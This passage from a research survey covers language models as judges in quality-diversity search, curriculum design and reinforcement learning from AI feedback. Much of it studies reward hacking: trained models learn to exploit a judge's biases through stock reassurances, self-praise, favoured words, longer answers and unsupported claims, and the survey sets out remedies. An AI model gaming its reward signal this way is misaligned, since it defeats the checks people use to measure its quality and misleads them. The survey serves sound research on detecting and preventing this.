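QDAIF's lead over the fixed prompt is negligible, and readers rated the fixed prompt's texts higher on average. Each row covers only 15 texts, five from each of three tasks. The researchers took five texts spread along the axis from each method's output, which may also have hidden some of QDAIF's advantage, because such a sample can't show how many of the other cells the method had filled. The study supports the claim that QDAIF produces varied texts of reasonable quality, but it doesn't show that readers would prefer them to the output of a much simpler method.

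The evidence that the judge can sort texts by kind is stronger. Across the whole study, the judge's label matched a reader's 73% of the time, as often as two readers' labels matched each other. When both readers agreed on a label, the judge agreed with them 82% of the time, and 95% of the time if that label was something other than neutral.

### When the scores stop meaning much

Readers generally gave higher ratings to texts that the judge scored higher for quality. But this relationship disappeared for texts scored between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect reward hacking, perhaps through certain phrasings. Search makes this more likely because it keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell, including any that the judge has overrated.

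The hand-written examples seem to have limited the loss of quality. When QDAIF started without them, the judge's QD scores were roughly comparable even though the average rating from readers fell from 3.900 to 2.233. Writing three examples per task takes far less work than collecting thousands of human labels, but the examples still supplied part of the standard for good writing.

The judge's scores also failed to reflect an improvement. On the romance-to-horror task, the researchers replaced the 13-billion-weight model that wrote the stories with models of 30 and 70 billion weights. Readers' average rating rose from 3.43 to 3.60 and then 4.03, while the QD score showed no clear trend and was lowest for the largest model. The QD score depends on variety as well as quality, so it need not rise when readers' ratings do. Still, someone relying on the QD score alone would have had no reason to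 choose the largest model.

The researchers tried replacing the judge with a simpler automatic measure based on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They scored each opinion piece by how close its embedding was to that of a short description of the task. This search ended up with texts that nearly repeated the description. In all four matched comparisons, readers gave higher ratings to the texts from the search with a prompted judge.

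### Poems on request

For poetry, the grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five forms, such as haiku and limerick, and five tones, such as dark and romantic. GPT-4 made each variant by rewriting an existing poem in a different form and tone. It then named the new poem's form and tone and rated its quality from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD score across all 25 cells was 250.

After 200 iterations, QDAIF scored 130. Asking for 200 random poems scored 76, and repeatedly rewriting the same starting poem scored 99. The last method used the same rewriting instruction as QDAIF, so QDAIF's lead over it suggests that building on earlier results helped. QDAIF left some cells empty, including some for limericks.

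The researchers then told GPT-4 which form and tone to aim for in each rewrite. This version scored about the same as a method without evolution, which asked for a very good poem in a randomly chosen form and tone. If a user can name every cell in a prompt, asking for each one may work as well as searching. The researchers argue that rewriting also lets a new poem keep imagery from the one it came from, a benefit the QD score doesn't measure.

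### The axes people forget

The judge could place a story on an axis, but the researchers had to choose the axes. In one test, they used an axis that ran from stories with a heroic spy to stories with a heroic politician. Many of the stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other. A writer would probably care about variety in that relationship, but the grid didn't reward it. The researchers suggest asking a language model to propose axes, but someone would still have to decide whether they were good.

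*Evolve to Inspire* (2025) describes the same difficulty with images. The researchers tried QDAIF with axes such as detail and style, using GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-VL as judges. They found that the judges' assessments were too crude and inconsistent to guide the search, and that choosing suitable axes burdened users. Their system uses novelty search instead.

### Learnable but dull

A grid also doesn't help much when a search is meant to discover kinds of things nobody has thought of. The system then needs a way to tell whether a discovery is worth pursuing, a quality researchers in this field call *interestingness*.

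Novelty is an obvious candidate for a formula, but there are endless ways to be new and trivial. A robot in a kitchen could put a fork in a slightly different place every day and never repeat itself. Another candidate is *learning progress*, which favours tasks at which the system is currently improving. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, measured it from two running averages of the system's success rate on a task, one of which responds more slowly to change:

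learning progress = |recent success rate − slower-moving success rate|

They first adjusted both rates to give more weight to changes on tasks with low success rates. The formula gives low scores to tasks the robot has mastered and tasks it always fails, because the robot makes little progress on either. It uses the absolute difference between the rates, so tasks the robot is forgetting also score highly. But the robot can get steadily better at one arrangement of cutlery after another, and each would score as highly as learning to cook.

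OMNI still weights training tasks by learning progress, but it also uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. The prompt describes the environment and lists what the system can already do, and the model labels each remaining task as interesting or boring. OMNI then multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. For example, if learning progress gives "make a pickaxe" a weight of 0.1 and "collect seven pieces of wood" a weight of 0.2, and the model labels only the wood task boring, the wood task's weight falls to 0.0002. The system then practises making a pickaxe 500 times as often as collecting wood.

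Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They treated 15 tasks from the game as interesting, then added 90 boring tasks, which repeated an interesting task a certain number of times, and 1,023 tasks that the system would always fail. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, each made of up to five instructions, such as going to a ball and then opening a door. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting in Crafter, and GPT-4 did so in BabyAI.

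A third environment, a simulated kitchen, had an unlimited number of possible tasks, so GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the system had completed each one. In one example, the system could find a potato and a knife but couldn't pick up an apple, and GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in the kitchen.

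| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, interesting or boring | Crafter, interesting only | BabyAI | Kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

In Crafter, the system with the interest filter even learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them. This is probably because the boring tasks repeat the interesting ones, so a system that is good at collecting wood can usually collect several pieces.

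These large improvements are weaker evidence about interestingness than they seem. In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were plain repetitions. In further tests, the boring tasks were combinations of interesting tasks or the same tasks in different words, and the filter helped again. A model could do well on all of these tests by recognising redundancy, without being able to judge what is worth discovering. The filter also did almost as well as one the researchers built using their own knowledge of which tasks were interesting, which confirms that the model recovered their definition.

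In the kitchen, the other two methods used randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard. GPT-4 proposed tasks that were easier as well as more sensible, so the result doesn't separate the effect of choosing interesting tasks from the effect of choosing easier ones.

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it. If they trained a task generator to produce tasks that the model rated as interesting, the ratings might eventually stop indicating whether a task was interesting. They suggest updating the model with new human judgements as often as necessary.

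### Judging a task after writing it

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to environments as well as tasks. Language models propose a task for a simulated robot and write the program that creates the surroundings and the reward. For the task of crossing a bridge with moving segments, the program builds the bridge, moves the segments, rewards progress and ends the attempt if the robot falls.

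The prompt already includes an instruction to generate something interesting, but it contains only a few earlier tasks because the full archive wouldn't fit. After generating a task, OMNI-EPIC therefore finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and a language model judges whether the new one is interestingly different from them. If not, the system discards it before training. Faldor and colleagues compare this to researchers who get an idea from a few papers and then check the literature to see whether it is new.

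In one short run with training, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the later check rejected 1. After robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, which a robot also learned to cross.

To measure the effect of asking for interesting tasks, Faldor and colleagues removed the request from the prompt and skipped the later check. They used embeddings to place the generated tasks on a map, and found that the full system covered significantly more of it. This measure doesn't depend on the judge's opinion, but it shows only that the tasks were more varied. The researchers also assumed that robots could learn every task, and they ran each version of the system only three times.

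They then counted the tasks that were new, learnable and interesting in runs with actual training. The full system again did significantly better, but a language model decided which tasks were interesting, so the researchers were partly measuring whether selecting for a model's approval leads to more approval from a model.

The system also needed a way to tell whether a robot had succeeded. Models that process images were not accurate enough, so a language model wrote a function to check each task. The functions' verdicts matched those of 50 human participants 72.7% of the time. When a function wrongly reports success, the archive lists a failed task as a skill to build on.

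### Do people find the same things interesting?

For *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues asked 12 language models and 63 people with some college maths to rate competition problems for interest and difficulty. Each model's ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average interest ratings. When the researchers split the people into two groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models did about as well as could be expected.

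However, there were only 18 problems, all written by people, whereas a search has to judge candidates written by models. When Mishra and colleagues tested the models on model-written problems, even the best model accounted for only about 11% of the variation, which was not statistically significant. This may be partly because the prompts had asked for interesting problems, so the problems differed less in how interesting they were. But the models that agreed best with people about human-written problems were not reliably better on the model-written ones, so a good result on existing human work is weak evidence that a judge can guide a search.

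Most models also confused how interesting a problem was with how difficult it was. For a typical person, the two ratings were only moderately related, but for the reasoning models, one accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the other. A search that used such a model to find interesting problems might mostly collect hard ones.

### An archive without a grid

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) replaced the fixed grid with direct comparisons between candidates. Its system recommends options, such as companies for Disney to buy, and gives a reason for each. The list of companies is fixed, but the possible reasons for buying one are unlimited. A statistical rule picks a company that looks promising or differs from those already in the archive. Claude Sonnet 5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 then writes the reason, using three earlier recommendations as examples.

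A GPT-5.6 judge compares the new recommendation with the three most similar ones in the archive. If the judge rates it as novel, the system adds it to the archive. Otherwise, the judge chooses between it and its closest neighbour, and the system keeps the winner. The two appear in random order, and the judge isn't told which is new. Using a judge from another developer reduces the risk of self-preference. The random order stops position bias from consistently favouring new or old recommendations, but position bias can still decide individual comparisons.

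Nobody has to name the axes in advance, but the embedding model now determines which recommendations count as similar. The novelty rule also lets in weak recommendations if they are different enough. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the reasons, the Disney archive held 214 recommendations after 1,000 evaluations, and their quality averaged only 2.91 out of 10. This was still better than a version that picked companies at random, which archived 135 recommendations with an average of 2.51.

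The full system used the judge's scores to choose companies, and the same scores measured its success, so the Disney result doesn't show that a person would find the recommendations better. In one test, which recommended children's books, Ishida and colleagues instead used the reader's own star ratings as the quality score. With Claude Sonnet 5 and one reader's books, the full system and the version with random choice both averaged 4.15 out of 5, and an even simpler version averaged 4.17. The full system's archive was somewhat larger. But each rating was for the book, regardless of the model's reason for recommending it, so this test couldn't show whether the search had found better reasons.

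## Training on a model's verdicts, and how the verdicts are exploited

The searches in the last section kept the outputs that a judge rated highest but did not change the model that wrote them. A judge's verdicts can also train the writing model, so that its answers to new prompts score higher without any search. When the reward comes from a model's verdicts instead of human labels, the method is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF.

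The judge's mistakes also do more harm in training than in search. When the judge overrates a story, a search stores one bad story, but a model trained on that verdict may repeat the story's flaws in everything it writes.

### Principles in place of harm labels

RLAIF got its name from the second stage of Constitutional AI. The first stage produced a model fine-tuned on its own revised replies. The second has four steps:

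1. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each of 182,831 prompts that try to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. Another language model, the feedback model, reads both replies and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. It gives a probability that each reply is the better one under that principle.
3. A preference model learns from these verdicts and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
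4. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

People still judged helpfulness but did not label harm. The preference model also saves computation, because a large judge doesn't have to evaluate every reply generated during the last step.

The preference model is trained to match the feedback model's probabilities. Suppose the feedback model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the preference model matches this when it scores A higher than the other reply by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Training on a label that only recorded a win for A would keep pushing the two scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing labels.

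When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were overconfident, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. With this limit, no verdict implied a score gap above 0.41. Without it, the trained models learned to give more extreme replies.

Crowdworkers then chatted with pairs of models and chose between their replies. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged those trained on AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained on AI feedback also almost never answered a sensitive question with a stock refusal.

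The comparison was somewhat biased toward the AI-trained models. The crowdworkers were told to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one. The human harm labels were collected before that instruction, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably rewarded evasion. Part of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than a better judge. Still, with written principles the researchers could change the instructions without collecting new harm labels.

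In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues compared human feedback with AI feedback, using an off-the-shelf model as the judge. They found that the two worked about equally well, according to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024).

Constitutional AI also produced an early example of an exploited judge. After too much training, the models became overly harsh or added a stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to harmful prompts. The preference model presumably scored replies with such phrases slightly higher whatever the question was. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

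### One model as writer and judge

The preference model in Constitutional AI stays fixed during reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to improve along with the model writing the outputs, so they used one model for both jobs.

The researchers began with Llama 2 70B and two datasets. The first had 3,200 prompts with good human-written answers. The second had 1,630 examples of judging, based on answers that people had ranked. A model wrote a justification and a score for each answer, and the researchers kept these only if the scores matched the human ranking.

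After fine-tuning on this data, the model generated its own training material. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts resembling the human ones. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and scored every answer out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It scored each answer three times. The system averaged these scores and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, unless they tied.

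The model then trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which needs no separate preference model. DPO treats the change in an answer's probability as its score:

score(answer) = β × ln(P(answer) now / P(answer) before training)

Training adjusts the model so that the winner of each pair outscores the loser, using the same formula and penalty as a preference model. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training makes the winner 100 times as likely and the loser one hundredth as likely, the score gap is 0.1 × ln(10,000) = 0.92, which gives a 72% chance of preferring the winner.

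The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, and how often the model ranked two answers the same way people did.

| Round | Training data | Win rate | Agreement with people | Answer length compared with round 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Human seed data | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3,964 self-judged pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 6,942 self-judged pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

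Only rounds 2 and 3 used the model's own verdicts. The win rate doubled over those rounds, but the answers also became much longer, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced GPT-4's judgments. The researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they also favoured the later rounds. The model gained little in mathematics and logical reasoning.

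Most of its skill as a judge came from people. The 1,630 judging examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, while two rounds of self-training added 3 points. The scoring instructions mattered even more, since a different five-point prompt, tested before the judging examples were added, reached only 26.6% agreement, compared with 65.1%.

Mathematics allows a stricter test of self-judging because a program can check the answers afterwards. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on number puzzles, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, using a method later called RLSR (reinforcement learning from self-reward). A fixed copy of the same model marked each solution right or wrong without seeing a correct answer.

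Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge. With three of them, the model eventually learned to get credit for wrong solutions, and its real performance suffered. With the most explicit prompt, performance improved by about 20%, roughly as much as when a program supplied the reward. The researchers had refined the prompt to reduce false approvals, which they could measure only because a program could identify the right answers. That isn't possible with short stories.

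In another experiment, the judge was weaker at the task than the model it trained. GPT-4o scored 42% on the qualifying exam for an integration contest at MIT, while a small reasoning model scored 50%. Training on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the small model's average score to 67%. This supports the idea that checking an integral can be easier than finding it, though the exam has only 20 problems.

### A list of requirements for each prompt

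The marks that a judge gives against a rubric can also serve as the reward, with a separate rubric for each prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual calculation. Each requirement has a weight, which is negative if it describes something the answer should avoid:

reward = (weights of desired items present + sizes of the weights of unwanted items avoided) / sum of the sizes of all weights

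Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure medicine. This invented rubric has four items:

| Requirement | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks which medicine the person takes | 2 | No | Yes |
| Tells the person to stop their prescribed medicine | −5 | No | Yes |

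Answer A gets (5 + 3 + 5) / 15 = 0.87. Answer B meets all three positive requirements but gets 10 / 15 = 0.67 because it gives dangerous advice. If nobody had thought to write the last item, B would get full marks and A would get 0.80.

The reward then enters a training method such as *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the system compares each reward with the group's average:

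advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely.

Rubrics can work better than overall ratings. According to *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study called *Rubrics as Rewards* found that training with rubrics improved results by up to 31% over training on overall ratings. The improvement was measured on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

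Some laboratories have disclosed similar methods. Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a version of the model that compares K2's answers using rubrics, including some written by people and some that target reward hacking. Tasks with checkable answers help keep this judge accurate. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one reward from a language model that compares an answer with a reference answer, and another from a preference model trained on human choices.

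DeepSeek was more cautious in its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1. It used fixed rules to check answers for the version trained purely by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, because it had found that learned reward models could lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. These reports show that leading developers use model judges, but give much less information about how often the judges are wrong.

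### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

A judge accurate enough to compare finished models may still be a poor source of rewards. When researchers use it to compare models, the answers weren't written to suit that judge. Training changes the answers in response to the judge's scores, so any feature it overrates becomes more common, including features that were too rare to matter when researchers first tested the judge.

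Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias is a consistent preference for something other than quality, such as a favourite phrase. The noise varies unpredictably.

Suppose a model writes many answers to one prompt, and each answer's score is the sum of quality, bias and noise. Across these answers, quality has a variance of 4, and bias and noise each have a variance of 1. If the three are independent and normally distributed, the points an answer scores above average split among them, on average, in proportion to their variances. An answer that scores 3 points above average is expected to have 2 points of extra quality, 0.5 of bias and 0.5 of noise, so rewarding it mostly rewards quality.

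Once the model has learned the improvements within its reach, its answers differ less in quality. If the variance of quality falls to 0.5 while the other variances stay the same, a 3-point lead reflects, on average, only 0.6 points of quality, along with 1.2 of bias and 1.2 of noise. The model can learn to use the favourite phrase every time, but it can't learn to reproduce the noise, which has no stable cause in the text.

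GRPO can make this worse because it rescales small differences. If four answers receive rewards of 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.88, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73, which is more than the best answer got in the earlier example, where the rewards differed by up to 0.4. A small bias can therefore have a large influence once all the answers are about equally good.

In this simple model, quality keeps rising, though more and more slowly. It falls only if the feature that the judge favours displaces something better. For example, a judge that rewards thorough answers may lead a language model to add claims in which it has low confidence.

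Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured such a rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large preference model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller preference models on its choices. They then optimised language models against the small ones and tracked the large one's score. They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by

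*d* = √(average of ln(P after training / P before training)),

where the average covers answers that the trained model writes. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the change in the large model's score:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α reflects how useful the small model's signal is at first, and β reflects how quickly that usefulness declines. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks where ln *d* = α/β − 1 = 1.5, or *d* ≈ 4.5. The improvement there is 4.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 1.5) ≈ 1.8. By *d* = 10, the improvement has fallen to 0.8, even though the training score may still be rising.

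Using the large preference model as a substitute for people made it possible to take thousands of measurements cheaply, but the curve can't show where human approval would peak.

### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in rubric training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 independently marked the answers throughout training, but its marks were never used as rewards.

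Before training, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical requirements and 76% of science requirements. GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts matched on 92% of each. GPT-4o-mini might therefore seem a reasonable cheap option.

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, its scores rose steeply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the requirements for which the trained model had newly gained credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

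| Training judge | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, most of the apparent new progress was false. The stronger judge also gave undeserved credit, but the problem didn't grow.

HealthBench, whose rubrics weren't used in training, showed a similar difference. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, and the model had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score kept rising and finished at 0.316. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini at about the same rate as the 7-billion-parameter model.

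The judges gave undeserved credit mainly by accepting answers that met only part of a requirement, treating implied points as stated, or accepting a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but both models made the three kinds in nearly the same proportions.

### A correctly marked rubric can still mislead

Even a judge that marks every item correctly can reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the one trained on medical questions using the strong judge. The panel's three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they assessed the answers without them.

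The judges also rated both models from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall quality rating fell by 1.02.

The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a particular format. Less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can fairly easily list what a good medical answer should mention, but not every false or irrelevant thing it might add. As training continued, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

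This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't train on rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each version only once, and the judges without rubrics have their own biases. But a bias towards long answers can't explain why those judges preferred the shorter originals.

### Planting a bias on purpose

With an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell which bias a model has exploited or when the exploitation began. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding a known bias to the judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored answers against a rubric. Another checked each answer for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The features were certain words, a tone of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a particular format.

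They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. In the other two, the model didn't learn to exploit the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

The gap also appeared in tests that didn't include the bonus. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Ordinary rubric training, with no planted bias, raised the score to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Training with the word bonus raised it to 44.4, less than half the gain from ordinary training.

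Some biases took much longer to exploit than others. On the instruction-following data, the model began to exploit the word bonus at about step 116, the format bonus at step 301 and the self-praise bonus at step 478. Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio for each rewarded feature over the first 60 steps of training. The ratio is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers and below 1 if it is less common. It was 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise.

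This suggests that a bias is particularly easy to exploit if the favoured feature already accompanies good work. Training for quality makes the feature more common, which gives the model more opportunities to earn the bonus. It also makes the problem harder to notice early, because quality improves as the feature becomes more common. However, the pattern is based on only six exploited runs, and a planted bonus is simpler than the mixture of biases in a real judge.

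### Better judges, or more of them

The most direct remedy is a more accurate judge. Mahmoud and colleagues greatly reduced undeserved credit and roughly halved the loss in overall quality by replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. However, a stronger judge costs more and can't supply requirements missing from the rubric.

Using several judges can make exploitation harder if they make different mistakes. If one judge likes lists and another doesn't, averaging their scores weakens the reward for lists. Using the lowest score instead requires an answer to satisfy every judge. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against groups of preference models. This reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the preference models in a group often made the same errors.

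Those were trained preference models, so the result may not carry over exactly to prompted judges. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. Adding a second judge with the same weakness would give little protection against it.

### Training the judge as well

Another approach is to improve the judge during training. Yuan and colleagues' model got slightly better at judging, but only as a side effect of training on answers. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which Tianhao Wu and colleagues published in 2024, the model writes answers, judges them, and then compares pairs of its own judgements. It trains on the judgements it rates higher as well as on the answers. This raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%.

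*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rewards the judge for consistency instead. For each prompt, Qwen3-8B writes four answers and compares all six pairs four times each, with the order swapped half the time. An answer's reward depends on how often it wins. Each of the 24 judgements earns a reward if its winner also ranks higher overall. To reduce length bias, the system counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and gives more credit when the shorter one wins.

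This raised Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 52.37% to 59.90%. Ou and colleagues also ran Meta-Rewarding and Self-Rewarding from the same starting model, without the human seed data for those methods. Meta-Rewarding reached 54.73%, while Self-Rewarding fell to 51.29%. Training the judge therefore seems to help, although Yuan and colleagues' model had learned most of its judging from the seed data that was removed here.

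Ou and colleagues also used ROUGE-L as the reward to train a model to write summaries. GPT-4o preferred SERL's summaries to this model's in 99% of cases. SERL's summaries were almost five times as long, which may explain some of the preference, but the result fits the earlier finding that optimising for ROUGE-L produces poor summaries.

Neither method checks the judge against anything outside the model. A judge that always prefers flattering answers is consistent, so SERL would reward its judgements and might strengthen the bias.

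### Dropping rubric items at random

A fixed rubric gives the model the same target at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies the target by removing a random 30% or 50% of the requirements before calculating each reward. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced list, so their rewards stay comparable. If the model has learned a trick to satisfy one requirement, the trick doesn't raise the reward when that requirement is removed.

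Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered questions from a different source, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers. Without dropout, the score Claude gave the model on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% at about step 240 and then fell. The score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, reaching 72%, and the gap between the two judges grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

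The table shows Claude's scores with and without dropout. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Requirements dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the requirements dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The effect varied across smaller models, and for the smallest, dropping half the requirements made no difference to the late medical average.

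Dropout can be less effective when a rubric contains similar items. If three items all require clear organisation, and the system drops each independently with a probability of 50%, it drops all three together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried grouping similar items and dropping them together, which improved the scores further at the same dropout rate.

Stopping training early may be a simpler remedy than dropout. In science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5, well above the late average of any run with dropout, so stopping it then would have helped more than dropout did. But the training judge's verdicts did not show when the peak had passed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

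Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find that moment without a strong judge. At intervals, the model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking or grew again at about the time the panel's scores peaked. In all four main runs, the two turning points were within 100 steps of each other. The measure can't detect whether the rubric itself leaves out something important.

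### Repairing rubrics before training

A gap in a rubric is easier to fix before a model has learned to exploit it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics by having one language model write a bad answer that should still get full marks under the rubric. In one example, the rubric asks only for the capital of France, so an answer can name Paris, place it in Asia and still get full marks.

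If a second model confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, a third revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a review finds that the other requirements are still valid. It then attacks the new rubric, for up to seven rounds.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Rubrics written directly from the prompt favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired ones. When the method only constructed answers and revised the rubric, without trying to exploit it, the figure was 72.8%, so the attempts to exploit the rubric seem to account for much of the improvement. Training on the repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

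An attack by a prompted model is still easier to withstand than thousands of training steps, and another model decides whether each attack succeeded. Qin and colleagues show how much that decision can matter. They had 11 models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't settle, so an honest answer had to say so. An attacking model then tried to score at least as well as the honest answer while making an unsupported claim. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric.

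For one rubric writer, Qin and colleagues kept the same rubrics, answers and scores from 45 difficult tasks and changed only the setup that checked for unsupported claims. The measured success rate of the attacks was 33%, 67% and 76% with the three checkers. How well a rubric appears to resist attack therefore depends heavily on who or what checks the attacks.

### Checking the judge against real results

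Real measurements can correct a judge as training changes the outputs it evaluates. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their method, LM2LM, trains Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the way small language models learn, such as a different optimiser. The effects of these changes can be measured, but doing so for every proposal would take too many resources.

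Truly testing a proposal means training a small model with it and measuring how well that model predicts text. Lin and colleagues estimate that one ordinary reinforcement learning run would need 25,600 such tests. At 45 hours of processor time each, the tests would cost over $16 million. LM2LM therefore uses GPT-6 Sol as a judge to predict how much each new proposal would help. The judge's prompt contains the results of 100 real experiments.

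The system pauses three times during training to run some of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol currently rates highest and adds the measured results to its prompt. The highest-rated proposals are the most useful to check because training is about to make them more common.

In one case, GPT-6 Sol predicted that a change to the optimiser would bring an improvement of 0.7 to 1.25 on the reward scale. When the researchers tested the change, it brought a loss of 1.46. Without updated records, training had raised the share of such proposals for one family of models from 30% to 79% by step 64. The share fell to 8% when the judge's prompt included the measured result.

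Lin and colleagues also extended the training to 128 steps and measured how often GPT-6 Sol correctly predicted which of two proposals would work better. With a fixed set of records, its accuracy fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, worse than guessing. With four updates to the records, its accuracy at step 128 was still 61%.

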